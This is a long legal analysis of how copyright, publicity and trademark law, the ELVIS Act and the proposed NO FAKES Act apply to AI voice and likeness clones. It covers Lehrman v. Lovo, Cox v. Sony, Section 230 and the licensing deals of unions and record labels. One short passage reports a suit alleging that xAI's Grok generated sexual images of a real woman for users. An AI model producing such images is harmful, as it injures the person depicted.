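Unlike most performers, the actors had registered copyrights in their recordings, and Oetken found it plausible that they had never transferred them to Lovo. They still lost the claim over the clones, because Genny generated new speech in their voices. He thought they were in effect asking for copyright in the voices themselves. He did not decide whether a model would infringe by generating a perfect copy of a protected recording from scratch, since nobody alleged that Genny had done so.

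The trademark claims came closer to protecting the voices. Oetken accepted that a voice can identify a person just as a picture can, and that a claimant need not be a celebrity. But a trademark has to identify the source of a product, and Lehrman's clients were paying for the sound of his voice. Oetken compared the actors with Babe Ruth's daughters, who lost a case in 1990 over photographs of the baseball player in a calendar. The photographs were the calendar's contents, and buyers would not have taken them as a sign of who published it.

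He also worried about treating a voice as a trademark. Trademark infringement does not require intent, so Lehrman could sue a new actor who happened to sound like him. Trademark rights can also be transferred. Jacques Cousteau had assigned his to the Cousteau Society, which later stopped his granddaughter from using his name and likeness in her business.

### Why the identity claims went ahead

New York's Civil Rights Law fitted the complaint better because it protects a person's voice. Lovo argued that the law's older sections on living people must exclude digital replicas, since the state's law on dead performers expressly mentions them and the older sections do not. Oetken disagreed because New York's highest court had already held that a computer-generated image can count as a portrait, so the legislature did not need to mention replicas of the living. That 2018 ruling came in the actress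 Lindsay Lohan's suit over a video game character, which she lost because the character wasn't recognizably her. Oetken added that a voice clone might be worse than older kinds of misuse, since a company can make one from a short recording and have it say anything indefinitely.

Lovo also raised a more serious objection, that the actors had sued too late. Claims under this law expire one year after the first publication, and Lovo had published the voices well before May 2023. But a new publication restarts the one-year period, and Oetken thought the actors might be able to show one because Genny kept producing new clips in their voices. If other courts agree, a company that keeps selling a voice clone can't easily defeat a claim by pointing to the age of its first clip.

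On the consumer protection claim, Oetken reasoned that Lovo had sold its customers something worth less than it promised, because New York law forbids some commercial uses of a cloned voice without the actor's written consent.

Oetken never decided the training claim on its merits. The actors filed a new complaint on July 31, 2025, according to *lerhman v lovo*, a timeline of the case on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Lovo argued in its *Reply Memorandum of Law in support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that the training claim was still speculative and did not show which exclusive right Lovo had infringed. The court scheduled a hearing for June 16, 2026, but on May 27 Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a business's assets, according to its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026). Oetken paused the case the next day, and no further ruling had been reported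 by early December. Lovo estimated its assets at about $245,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026), so the actors may collect little even if they win.

### When copyright blocks an identity claim

Lovo suggested in passing that federal copyright law displaced New York's statute. Oetken rejected the idea in a footnote, reasoning that the statute protects a person's identity. Other defendants have had more success with this argument, called preemption. Under section 301 of the Copyright Act, a state cannot create its own version of copyright. Courts in California reject a state claim if it concerns the kind of thing that copyright covers, such as a recording, and gives the claimant a right equivalent to a copyright owner's, such as the right to stop copying.

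In 1988 the Ninth Circuit allowed Bette Midler's claim over an imitation of her voice, which copyright does not cover. Ford's advertising agency had licensed the song "Do You Want to Dance" from its copyright owner for a television commercial and asked Midler to sing it. When her agent declined, the agency hired one of her former backup singers and told the singer to sound as much like Midler as possible. Midler sought nothing for the use of the song. A jury later awarded her $400,000.

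In Debra Laws's case, the voice on the disputed record was her own. In 2002 Elektra's agent licensed a sample of her 1981 recording "Very Special" for "All I Have", a duet by Jennifer Lopez and LL Cool J. Nobody asked Laws for permission or paid her. The song opens with about ten seconds of her recording, and shorter pieces repeat in the background. The song reached number one, and together with Lopez's album it netted more than $40 million.

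Debra Laws sued Sony under California's publicity law over the use of her voice and lost. In *Laws v. Sony Music Entertainment, Inc.* (2006), Judge Jay Bybee held that copyright law preempts a voice claim when a copyrighted recording contains the entire performance that the defendant allegedly took. Sony had used Laws's performance under a license from the company entitled to grant it, so her claim was an attempt to control the recording.

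Midler could object to an impersonator because she had never sold anyone the right to imitate her. Laws could not object to the sale of her own voice because she had signed away her recordings. She could have bargained for a veto over samples. Her contract did require her consent before anyone used the recordings to advertise other products, but not before anyone used them in other people's songs.

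A federal judge in California held in July 2026 that Midler also applies to a cloned voice. David Greene had sued over the male voice in Google's NotebookLM, and Google moved the case from state to federal court, arguing that he was really complaining about the copying of his recordings. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Greene v. Google LLC* (2026), a law firm's summary, the judge sent the case back because Greene's complaint was about the product's output, a voice that listeners would take for his, and any copying was only a means to that end. Google also argued that Midler covers only human imitators, but the judge wrote that Greene's claims were "just like those in Midler, but with AI rather than a voice actor."

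This ruling decided only which court should hear the case, under a strong presumption against moving cases to federal court, so Google may be able to raise preemption again as a defense. The judge also did not reach the second of the two questions. Still, the reasoning suggests that a complaint about a recognizable voice in the output resembles Midler's, while a complaint that a company copied recordings to train a model looks more like a copyright claim. Book narrators who say that Google and Meta used their voices to develop AI may therefore have their claims treated as copyright claims. Both companies asked judges in August to dismiss those suits, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026).

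### Altered footage

Films and photographs are harder cases because one picture can contain both a copyrighted work and a person's face. In 1996 a California appeals court ruled against actors who sued over the use of their names and faces when CBS distributed a film after a backer had refused to pay their salaries. The court treated the suit as an attempt to control their filmed performances, which are copyrightable, and held that federal law preempted it.

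Advertisers have had less success with the same defense. The clothing company Abercrombie & Fitch bought a photograph of surfers at a 1965 championship, printed it in a catalog with their names, and sold copies of the shirts they were wearing. In 2001, the Ninth Circuit let the surfers' lawsuit proceed because Abercrombie had used the men to sell shirts, even though it had the right to use the photograph.

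A studio can reissue an old film with little risk from its actors' publicity claims, but using a frame from the film to sell cars exposes it to them. Editing can also take a recording outside the owner's rights. In 2008 the Third Circuit considered a television program about the making of a football video game. The program used altered recordings of the late sportscaster John Facenda, which the National Football League's film company owned. The court held that copyright did not preempt his estate's publicity claim, partly because the program worked like an advertisement and Facenda had not agreed to endorse products.

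If a studio uses AI to alter footage of an actor so that she delivers a speech she never gave, her claim should survive, by analogy with Midler's case, because no copyrighted film contains that performance. The studio's best defense is that copyright gives it the right to make new works from its old ones. Courts have disagreed about how far this right extends. In the 1990s, a company with a license from Paramount put talking robots based on two regulars from the sitcom *Cheers* in airport bars. The actors George Wendt and John Ratzenberger sued because the robots looked like them, and the Ninth Circuit let the case proceed. Judge Alex Kozinski objected that Paramount owned the characters, and that the decision let actors veto what a copyright owner does with its own work. His argument would be stronger for a digitally altered film than for a robot in a bar. Studios are most likely to win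 when the changes are small, such as matching an actor's lips to a translated script.

### One clip and four possible claimants

Suppose a user asks a video generator for a 20-second clip of a living film actor, speaking in her own voice, in a famous scene from a studio film. The clip copies the character, costumes, set and dialogue, but uses no footage from the film. It is not satire, and the user posts it without labeling it as AI-generated, earns nothing from it, and knows the actor has not agreed. The generator's training data included the film, a photographer's portraits of her, and an album she made under an exclusive recording contract. The table lists what each party could claim over the clip. The NO FAKES Act and the Danish draft are not yet law.

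| | Studio | Photographer | Record label | Actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright | Strong claim over the scene and character | Only if a shot closely matches a portrait | Only if the clip contains its actual recording | None |
| State statutes | None | None | In Tennessee, may bring the actor's claim | Probably none in California or New York; probably a voice claim in Tennessee |
| NO FAKES Act | Only if she has licensed it the right | None | May enforce her right | Yes, for at least $5,000 |
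| German law | Copyright claim over the scene | Only if a shot copies a portrait | Only if the clip contains its recording | Yes, for both face and voice |
| Danish draft | Nothing new, but ordinary copyright applies | Nothing new | Nothing new | Yes, because viewers might think the clip is real |

The actor would have difficulty in California and New York because the clip does not advertise or sell anything. Federal copyright law should not preempt her claim in Tennessee, because the performance is new. In Denmark, an American actor would, like Drake, probably have to rely on the general ban on realistic imitations.

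In the United States, the studio has the quickest remedy. It can send a copyright takedown notice the same day and, if it registered the film in time, seek statutory damages. The actor may have to ask the studio to act for her, and the studio may prefer to leave a popular clip up. The photographer and the label have much weaker claims, even though the generator learned her face and voice partly from their work. Their best argument would be that training on their work infringed copyright, but whether such training is fair use is still disputed.

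Small changes to the clip would change who could object to it. If the user posted 20 seconds of the real film, the studio would have an even simpler case. The actor would have almost no case in the United States, because the 1996 CBS decision suggests that copyright would preempt her state claim, and an unaltered performance is not a digital replica under the NO FAKES Act. If the user kept the real footage but generated new words for her, both she and the studio could object. If the user put her in an ordinary kitchen with new dialogue, the studio would have no claim over the clip, because it owns the film and the character but not her face. Her claims would be the same as before, though she would have none in a state whose law covers only advertising, and nobody could send YouTube a valid copyright notice on her behalf.

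## Who is liable: the user, the host or the developer?

The person who posts a fake clip of an actor is the obvious defendant, but that person may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. The actor's lawyer will therefore consider suing the site that shows the clip and the company whose model generated it. Copyright owners have long made the same choice. Geddes (2024) recalls in *AI Liability for Intellectual Property Harms* that when studios objected to home taping, they sued Sony, which made the video recorders, rather than the viewers.

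A host's liability usually begins when it ignores a complaint. A developer may never see the clip, so lawmakers and judges need another reason to hold it responsible. In identity law they have mostly looked at what the developer built the tool to do, and in copyright at who made the copy and what the developer intended.

### Tools built to imitate particular people

Tennessee's ELVIS Act (Tennessee General Assembly, *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024*, 2024) covers suppliers of some tools as well as people who publish imitations. Anyone who makes available an "algorithm, software, tool, or other technology, service, or device" may be liable if its main function is to imitate a particular person and the supplier knows that the person did not authorize the imitation. The word "algorithm" suggests that a file of model weights counts even without an app. Chambers' *Artificial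 Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, reads the clause as covering developers.

The proposed NO FAKES Act has a similar rule, which makes a product unlawful if it meets any one of three tests. The table gives the decisive words of each law, using the bill text the U.S. Senate printed in June 2026.

| Test | Decisive words | Evidence that would matter |
|---|---|---|
| ELVIS Act | "primary purpose or function" is producing a "particular, identifiable individual's photograph, voice, or likeness" | What the tool mainly does |
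| NO FAKES, design | "primarily designed to produce" replicas of a "specifically identified individual or individuals" | What the company built it for |
| NO FAKES, use | "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from such replicas | What else customers do with it |
| NO FAKES, marketing | "marketed, advertised, or otherwise promoted" as designed for such replicas | What the company and its partners tell customers |

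Congress used nearly the same three tests in 1998 to ban tools that break the copy protection on films and music. In 2004 a federal court in California applied them to a program for copying DVDs, and its maker lost despite arguing that buyers would use it for lawful backups. The tests can be strict. But the NO FAKES version applies only to replicas of "specifically identified" people, and most AI products aren't built around anyone in particular.

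The bill also makes the supplier liable only if it knows that its product meets one of the tests or deliberately avoids finding out. The replicas must not be authorized by the person, the right holder or "the law". The maker of a tool for parodying one politician could argue that the law authorizes its output, since the bill permits satire. It is unclear whether this argument would succeed, because the bill doesn't explain when the law authorizes a replica.

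### The safe harbor for other tools

If a product meets none of the three tests, its supplier is not liable, "directly or secondarily", for replicas that customers publish. Unlike copyright's safe harbor for hosts, this protection has no further conditions. A developer would keep it even if it knew that thousands of customers were making replicas of Drake every day and did nothing to stop them.

The safe harbor covers only supplying the product. A developer that posts a fake of Drake to advertise its model has itself published a replica. A developer that shows customers' clips in a public feed has a host's duties for those clips. Sending a clip only to the customer who asked for it probably doesn't make it available to the public.

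Most of the hard cases depend on how a company builds and sells its product. A general video model, which can generate street scenes and cartoons as well as film stars, is not mainly meant to imitate anyone in particular, so it should not meet the Tennessee test for liability or the federal ones. The main risk for its developer is marketing. An advertisement that names a star and invites customers to put her in their own films could meet the third federal test, and so could one by an influencer whom the developer pays. A boast by a customer acting alone would not count.

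A customer of a voice-cloning service uploads perhaps a minute of somebody talking, and the service then reads out any text in that voice. The company is probably safe under the bill, because it didn't design the service with a specific person in mind. Tennessee's wording is less clear. Every voice the service produces belongs to a particular person, so a court could hold that producing such voices is the service's primary function. But the supplier also has to know that the person did not consent, which it can hardly know before a customer uploads anything, so that requirement better fits a tool built around a known person.

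The company's position is worse if it offers ready-made clones, as Lovo did when it sold copies of two voice actors under invented names. A court would have to decide whether the product is the whole service, with hundreds of voices, or each individual voice. It would also have to decide who must be able to identify the person behind the voice. Lovo knew whose voice "Kyle Snow" was, according to the actors' complaint, but its customers did not. A ready-made clone offered under a singer's real name is an easier case. The platform that listed models of Arijit Singh's voice with his name and photograph would probably meet the marketing test.

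The clearest case is a model fine-tuned (trained further, usually on a small set of examples) to sing like one celebrity. It does little else, so it meets the Tennessee test and at least two of the federal bill's tests. Under the bill, a fan who shares it publicly would owe the celebrity at least $5,000, the site hosting it would have to remove it after a proper notice, and the developer of the original general model would owe nothing. A fan who trained the model at home and never shared it would not be liable either, because the Tennessee law and the bill cover only tools that someone makes available.

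This emphasis on dedicated tools may become outdated. In 2023, a convincing imitation of Drake usually required a model trained on his voice. A general model that can imitate a singer from a few seconds of audio makes the dedicated model unnecessary, and the bill protects the general model's developer. The singer would then have to rely on complaints about individual songs.

### What a tool maker would owe

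For tools, the bill sets damages per product, not per fake. A company that sells a Drake generator would owe him $25,000 however many songs its customers made, or his actual losses plus its profits if those came to more. For a popular tool, the profits would matter far more than the fixed sum. A service with separate models of 500 singers could owe $12.5 million in fixed sums if all of them sued.

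The highest fixed sum, $750,000 per product, again applies only to careless online services. An app store that ignored notices about a Drake generator could owe that much, but a website devoted mainly to celebrity clones could not, because the bill excludes such sites from its definition of an online service. The site would have to act without waiting for a notice, but would pay only the ordinary $25,000 rate. This looks like a drafting mistake, though punitive damages could make up the difference if the site knew it was breaking the law.

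The bill doesn't mention training. A developer could train a general model on every recording Drake has made without owing him anything under the bill, even if it owed Universal under copyright law.

The revised NO FAKES Act preserves state claims over replica-making products if those claims existed on January 2, 2025, and its safe harbor limits only liability under the federal act. The maker of a voice-cloning service could therefore be protected under federal law and still have to defend itself in Tennessee. Fenwick's *Navigating AI Liability Under the Revised NO FAKES Act* (2026) expects the bill largely to replace existing state rules, which is too strong a claim for tools.

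### Copyright when the machine makes the copy

Copyright has no special test for AI tools. A person who copies a protected work without permission is a direct infringer even if they didn't know the work was protected. But they must have chosen to make the copy, a requirement called volition. In 2008 the Second Circuit held that customers who pressed a button to record programs on a cable company's central servers made the copies, even though the company owned the servers.

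AI developers can argue that a prompt is like that button. Disney and Universal say that Midjourney itself reproduces, displays and distributes their works, according to Radel-Cormann (2025), in *[US] Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney*. One of their examples is the prompt "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie". The studios seem to have the better argument. A recorder stores whatever program the customer picks, while Midjourney's model turns a four-word prompt into an image of Chewbacca, whose appearance it learned from training data that Midjourney chose. Geddes adds that a user who asks only for a male superhero and gets Captain America may not be liable. In such a case the company is the more natural defendant.

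Another defense of developers comes from an attorney quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*, who compared an AI image to an unfinished painting that the user may change before using it. The comparison may help in a fair-use argument about the user's purpose, but it is weaker as a defense to copying because an unfinished copy can still infringe. According to the same article, studios may have to litigate each output separately because the images differ. So far judges have let claims over outputs go ahead. A New York judge did so in December 2025 in the publisher Ziff Davis's case against OpenAI, according to Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025).

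### Copyright liability for what users do

If the user makes the copy, the copyright owner has to argue that the developer is responsible for the user's infringement. Until 2026, lower courts often held a company liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. In October 2025 a California judge let music publishers pursue such a claim against Anthropic because they had plausibly alleged that it knew people were using its chatbot to get song lyrics (Law360, *Music Publishers Can Pursue Copyright Suit Against Anthropic*, 2025).

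The Supreme Court changed the rule five months later, in a case about Cox Communications, an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over two years, a company working for Sony and other labels sent Cox 163,148 notices about subscribers who were sharing music illegally. Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement identified. A jury found Cox liable for infringing 10,017 works and awarded the labels $1 billion.

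On March 25, 2026, all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Cox in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of them that a company is liable for contributing to a user's copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used to infringe. The copyright owner must show either that the company induced infringement, for example by promoting its product as a way to get free music, or that it tailored the service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing that some customers infringe and failing to stop them is not enough.

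Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority "needlessly curtails secondary liability" (Axios, *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case*, 2026). In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, Ochoa (2026) read the opinion as apparently ending the old test of knowledge and contribution.

Contributory infringement claims against AI companies began to fall almost at once. The New York Times dropped its claim against OpenAI in June, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026). The same blog's *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims in lawsuits* (2026) predicted in July that most of the remaining claims would also fall, since a general chatbot has many lawful uses and evidence of inducement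 is hard to find. In August a judge refused to let the Times and the Daily News add new contributory infringement claims against Microsoft because they had not shown good cause for a late change (Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026)). Midjourney's July motion against the studios also relies on *Cox* and argues that they had not alleged any active encouragement, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). No ruling on that motion had been reported by early December.

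One surviving claim suggests how copyright owners may get around Cox. Authors sued the chip company NVIDIA over a toolkit for building language models, alleging that its scripts downloaded a dataset containing pirated books. NVIDIA compared the toolkit to Cox's internet service. The judge looked at the scripts instead of the whole toolkit and refused to dismiss the claim, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox*. If judges took the same approach to identity claims, a company could not defend offering one cloned voice by pointing out that the others on its menu are lawful.

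The Cox ruling also left vicarious liability unchanged. A company is vicariously liable if it profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. Cox had already won on this point in the appeals court because it earned nothing directly from its subscribers' piracy. AI developers are more exposed on control. Geddes points out that the maker of a video recorder loses control of it once it is sold, while a company that runs a model on its own servers can block prompts and filter results at any time. The copyright owner would still have to prove that the developer profited directly, perhaps by showing that customers subscribed to Midjourney to generate superheroes.

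After Cox, copyright and the NO FAKES Act treat tool makers similarly. Under both, a company is liable if it builds a product with little lawful use or promotes one for unlawful use, but not for merely making a general tool. They now differ more over hosts. The bill would make a host liable for ignoring a valid notice about a cloned voice, but under Cox, knowing about a pirated song is no longer enough to make a service liable as a contributor. The song's owner would have to rely on other claims, such as direct or vicarious infringement. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) expects profound effects on social networks and AI companies. If lower courts apply the ruling to sites that store users' uploads, YouTube could have a stronger legal reason to remove a fake Drake song than a pirated copy of a real one.

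### Does Section 230 cover identity claims?

Section 230 shields online services from most claims over what their users post, but it does not limit "any law pertaining to intellectual property". Courts disagree about whether that phrase includes state right of publicity laws.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held in *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007) that Section 230's exception for intellectual property does not cover state publicity claims. Perfect 10 published pictures of nude models, many of whom had signed over their publicity rights to it. It sued a payment company and a web host over client sites that had allegedly stolen the pictures. The court read "intellectual property" as federal intellectual property only, because a website would otherwise have to follow fifty different state laws. On this reading, Section 230 protects hosts against most state identity claims.

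The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, disagreed in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). Karen Hepp, a television newscaster in Philadelphia, discovered that a dating advertisement on Facebook was using a picture of her taken by a shop's security camera. The court let her sue by two votes to one. Congress had not written "federal" into the exception, and the majority thought that the right to control the commercial value of one's identity was a form of property. The same advertisement could therefore expose Facebook to a claim in Philadelphia but probably not in Los Angeles.

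A host's liability can depend on whether the law classifies a claim as privacy or intellectual property. New York's statute treats misuse of a person's image as a breach of privacy, so in 2023 a federal judge there held that a model's claim was not about intellectual property and that Section 230 protected Amazon and other retailers. People who ground identity in dignity usually expect that to strengthen their claim, but here the privacy classification defeated the model's case against the retailers. The NO FAKES Act would avoid this problem for federal claims by classifying its new right as intellectual property, but it would leave the disagreement about state claims unresolved.

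A company that generates the material itself has a much weaker case for immunity. Section 230 applies only to information from "another" provider, and anyone responsible even in part for creating the information counts as a provider. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, the law's main drafters, have said that it does not cover generative AI. A developer can reply that its model only carries out the user's instructions. That argument is strongest for a cloning service whose customer uploads both the voice sample and the script, and weakest for a service that supplies the voice, because the voice is what the claimant objects to.

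### Identity suits against developers

Kyland Young's early case against the face-swapping app Reface went ahead partly because the developer, NeoCortext, could not blame its users. NeoCortext itself had made the catalogue and the watermarked images that Young complained about. The judge also refused to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds, because swapping Young's face left the rest of him in the *Big Brother* setting that had made him known.

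Later claimants have sued over voices and songs. The table shows how the main cases stood in early December 2026.

| Claimant | Defendant | What the developer allegedly did | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyland Young | NeoCortext | Offered clips of him for face swaps | Judge refused to dismiss in 2023; NeoCortext appealed |
| Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage | Lovo | Sold clones of their voices | State identity claim survived in 2025; bankruptcy paused the case |
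| David Greene | Google | Gave NotebookLM a voice like his | Judge rejected Google's challenge to the complaint in October 2026 |
| Jason Isbell and others | Suno | Exploited their identities to generate songs | Judge refused to dismiss in November 2026 |
| Elvis Presley's rights holders | Suno | Imitated his voice | Filed in November 2026 |
| Book narrators | Google and Meta | Used their voices to develop AI | Companies asked for dismissal in August 2026 |

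In the first three cases the developer selected the person or the voice, so the claimants did not need to argue that the developer was responsible for a customer's choice. A Beijing court similarly ordered the company that built a cloned voice to pay, but found the cloud service that hosted it not liable. The US rulings all came at an early stage, before anyone had tested the evidence. Google can still try to show that the voice in NotebookLM belongs to somebody else.

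Isbell's case matters more for general-purpose developers, because Suno's customers write the prompts. Suno can argue that a customer who asks for a certain style, and gets a song that sounds like Isbell, made the choice. The musicians answer that Suno built its product from their identities. If they win, the developer of a general tool could be liable under state law for something the NO FAKES Act would excuse. The Act would probably not preempt their claims where those rest on state rules from before 2025.

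Some victims have avoided identity law altogether. In January 2026 the commentator Ashley St. Clair sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over sexual images of her that its chatbot Grok had made for users of the social network X. She argued partly that Grok was an unsafe product. This claim doesn't require a commercial use of her likeness, and it targets the company's design choices. It also suits cases where the same business generates the image and runs the site where people see it.

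No reported ruling has applied the tool clause of Tennessee's ELVIS Act. The Presley suit relies on the act, but Suno makes songs in many voices, so it can plausibly deny that producing Presley's is its primary function. His rights holders have a better chance under the part of the act that forbids making a person's voice available to the public. They would have to show that Suno, and not only the customer who shared the song, made his voice available.

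## Who ends up holding the right?

In 2005 Elvis Presley's daughter sold 85% of the business that controlled his name and image. The licensing company Authentic Brands Group has owned that share since 2013. The NO FAKES Act would not let a living singer sell the rights to her voice, but she could license them exclusively to a label, which could then decide who may imitate her.

The bill's supporters think people need a right they can license before they can bargain. In many states a studio can put an actor's replica in a film without paying, so the actor has nothing to sell. María Elvira Salazar, who sponsors the House bill, said in a statement from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office that "you own your identity". Bennett (2026), writing as general counsel of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, argues in *The NO FAKES Act is urgent, carefully crafted and constitutionally sound* that a federal property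 right in identity is long overdue.

Critics think people with little bargaining power will sign the right away. Rothman (2025), in *Revised No FAKES Act Still Poses Danger of Our Losing Control*, argued that the bill protected record labels, film companies and the owners of dead celebrities' rights better than the people depicted. Complete Music Update's *Music industry happy as NO FAKES Act progresses further in US Congress* (2026) reports that EFF, the digital-rights group, similarly warned that a background actor who signs a release on set, or anyone who clicks through a platform's terms, could lose control of their face for years.

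### What a person could sign away

The committee's June 2026 rewrite kept the ban on selling the right during life and the limits on licenses. Licenses last at most ten years for adults and five for children. A child's license also needs a court's approval and ends when the child turns 18. Every license must be in writing and give a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses.

The committee also tightened the rule on who can sign a license. The original text let an "authorized representative", such as a manager, sign for an adult. Rothman objected that young athletes, singers and models often sign sweeping management contracts, so somebody could license their replicas without their knowledge. The text the U.S. Senate printed in June requires living adults to sign personally, although a representative can still sign for a child.

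That change only partly addresses EFF's concern. In 2013 a federal appeals court held that clicking to accept a website's terms could count as a signed transfer of copyright, and a judge might treat a replica license the same way. Terms that allowed a platform to use members' replicas "for any purpose" should fail because they don't describe any particular use. Rothman thinks that "in audio-visual works" and promotions for a particular brand of soda are also too vague, but the bill doesn't rule out either. In The Regulatory Review's *Reintroduced No FAKES Act Still Needs Revision* (2025), she suggested requiring the person's further consent when a license can't describe each use, and she also wanted the person to have a lawyer. The sponsors adopted neither idea.

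A company with an invalid license has no authorization, but it could say that it did not know this because it believed the license was valid.

The bill also imposes no liability for conduct under a license signed before it becomes law. An actor who gave a studio broad permission in 2020 therefore could not use the bill against anything that permission covers.

The limits on licenses don't apply if a collective bargaining agreement governs the license and "addresses digital replicas". The bill sets no standard for that agreement, so a union could accept a 20-year term, or a children's license that no court has approved. Under the exemption, members' protection depends on what their union negotiates, and the exemption doesn't help people who don't belong to a union.

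### California's rule and the union's contracts

California's AB 2602, in force since January 2025, makes some replica clauses unenforceable. Three things must be true of the clause:

- It lets a company use a replica for work the person would otherwise have done in person.
- It lacks a reasonably specific description of the uses.
- Neither a lawyer nor a union represented the person in the way the law requires.

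A vague clause can therefore bind an actor whose lawyer negotiated it. AB 2602 also sets no time limit on a license. It covers older contracts if the company makes the new performance in 2025 or later, so the actor who signed in 2020 without a lawyer or union may get more help from California than from the federal bill. However, AB 2602 only cancels the company's permission. To recover money, she would still need a claim, and California's publicity statute doesn't give a living actor one over a replica in a drama.

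SAG-AFTRA's contracts regulate uses that neither law mentions. Its members approved a new four-year film and television contract in June 2026 with 91% of the vote, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). The old contract let producers use a replica to dub an actor into another language without consent. The new one requires consent for films that start shooting from July 2027, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Producers may still alter a performance without new consent if they stay within what was "scripted", which now means in a script the actor had received by the last day she performed the scene. Producers also can't replace striking actors with replicas that would require consent.

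Under the contract, a producer who sells a replica remains responsible for the actor's protections unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the obligations in writing. An actor can also have her own replica made and license it to producers, who must pay her at least the daily minimum, plus residuals where a human performance would earn them. This second arrangement is close to what the bill's supporters have in mind, since the actor keeps the replica and charges for each use.

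But an actor who refuses may lose the job. In *A.I. Consent* (2024), the union SAG-AFTRA told members that a producer can decline to hire someone who won't agree to a replica. The 2026 contract requires producers to have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan an actor, but they don't have to volunteer it. Video game performers have a better rule. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, employers mostly can't demand consent for future games when they first hire someone, and have to negotiate it later.

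A producer who finds replicas too expensive might generate an actor who resembles no real person, and then no performer would have a right to license. In the 2026 contract, producers say they won't put such a "synthetic" in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", even compared with a replica. The two sides did not define that phrase, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*.

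### What the music and film licenses gave performers

Labels have made their first AI licenses without a federal replica right. Universal Music Group (2025) announced that it and the song generator Udio planned to launch a licensed service in 2026. Universal's artists and songwriters can choose whether to take part. The label's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, told staff it would seek specific consent from any artist whose voice an AI product imitates, according to Complete Music Update's *Universal has settled its lawsuit with Udio and signed AI deals*. Warner said its artists would also control whether its licensee Suno used their voices.

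The pattern continued in September 2026, when Suno released its v6 models with Warner, BMG and Believe (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG*, 2026). Suno said it would retire its older models. KSL's *Suno releases new AI music models in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* described the new music as inspired by the work of "participating artists". The next day ElevenLabs (2026), a voice-AI company, announced a platform with Universal that will offer remixes and "personalized vocal experiences", also from participating artists.

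These deals partly support the bill's defenders, because the labels promised artists a choice over the use of their voices that copyright law didn't require. But the promises come from announcements and a staff memo. The contracts are private, and an artist may not be able to enforce a deal between her label and a developer. The word "participating" also doesn't specify who decides whether an artist takes part. A recording contract could contain advance consent, in which case the artist might not be asked about a particular deal.

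Artists may find it harder to withdraw their voices from an AI music service than to license them. Udio planned a closed service from which users could not export songs, so it could in principle withdraw a voice. Suno kept downloads in its deal with Warner, according to Music Business Worldwide's *After Universal, Warner, and Merlin deals, now Udio inks licensing agreement* (2026). If an artist withdraws her consent, Suno can stop generating new songs in her voice but can't recall the files its customers have saved.

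The labels promised much less about AI training, and they can usually license recordings for it without asking the singer. The American Federation of Musicians began a campaign in October 2026 for the right to refuse AI training and for a share of the licensing money, according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *‘Human Made, Human Paid’* (2026). Actors are in a similar position. If a studio licenses its films to an outside company to train a public AI system, the 2026 contract only requires the studio to notify the union and, on request, discuss the license.

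Disney's license with OpenAI made the same distinction between works and people. In December 2025 Disney agreed to let users of Sora, OpenAI's video app, generate more than 200 of its characters for three years. The license excluded performers' likenesses and voices. Disney could license Mickey Mouse without anyone else's consent, but a recognizable film actor might have sued over the use of their likeness, as the two actors from *Cheers* did. The deal collapsed after OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora.

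### A singer who leaves her label

Suppose the NO FAKES Act becomes law and a singer signs with a label in 2028. She gives the label an exclusive ten-year license to build a model of her voice and use it in "songs released under her name". In 2031 her recording contract ends and she signs with a rival label. The bill does not end the license when the recording contract ends, so her former label keeps it until 2038 unless her lawyer negotiated an earlier end.

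| | 2031 to 2038 | After 2038 |
|---|---|---|
| Old label releases a new song made with the model | Yes, under her name | Only with new consent |
| Old label keeps selling songs it has already released | Yes | Yes |
| Old label releases songs it generated earlier but held back | Yes | Disputed |
| Old label offers the model to the public | No, the license doesn't describe that use | No |
| She sings on her new label's records | Yes | Yes |
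| She licenses a voice clone to her new label | No, the old license is exclusive | Yes |
| Old label sues strangers over fakes of her | Yes | Probably |

For seven years, then, the old label could release synthetic albums that compete with her real ones.

The dispute after 2038 comes from a clause, criticized by Rothman, that lets a licensee keep using a replica that is already part of a recording, in a manner "consistent with the terms of that license". The label might generate a hundred songs in 2037 and release them through the 2040s. The singer could argue that a license to release songs until 2038 doesn't cover later releases, but the bill doesn't settle the point. It also doesn't require the label to delete the model, so she would have to watch for new releases.

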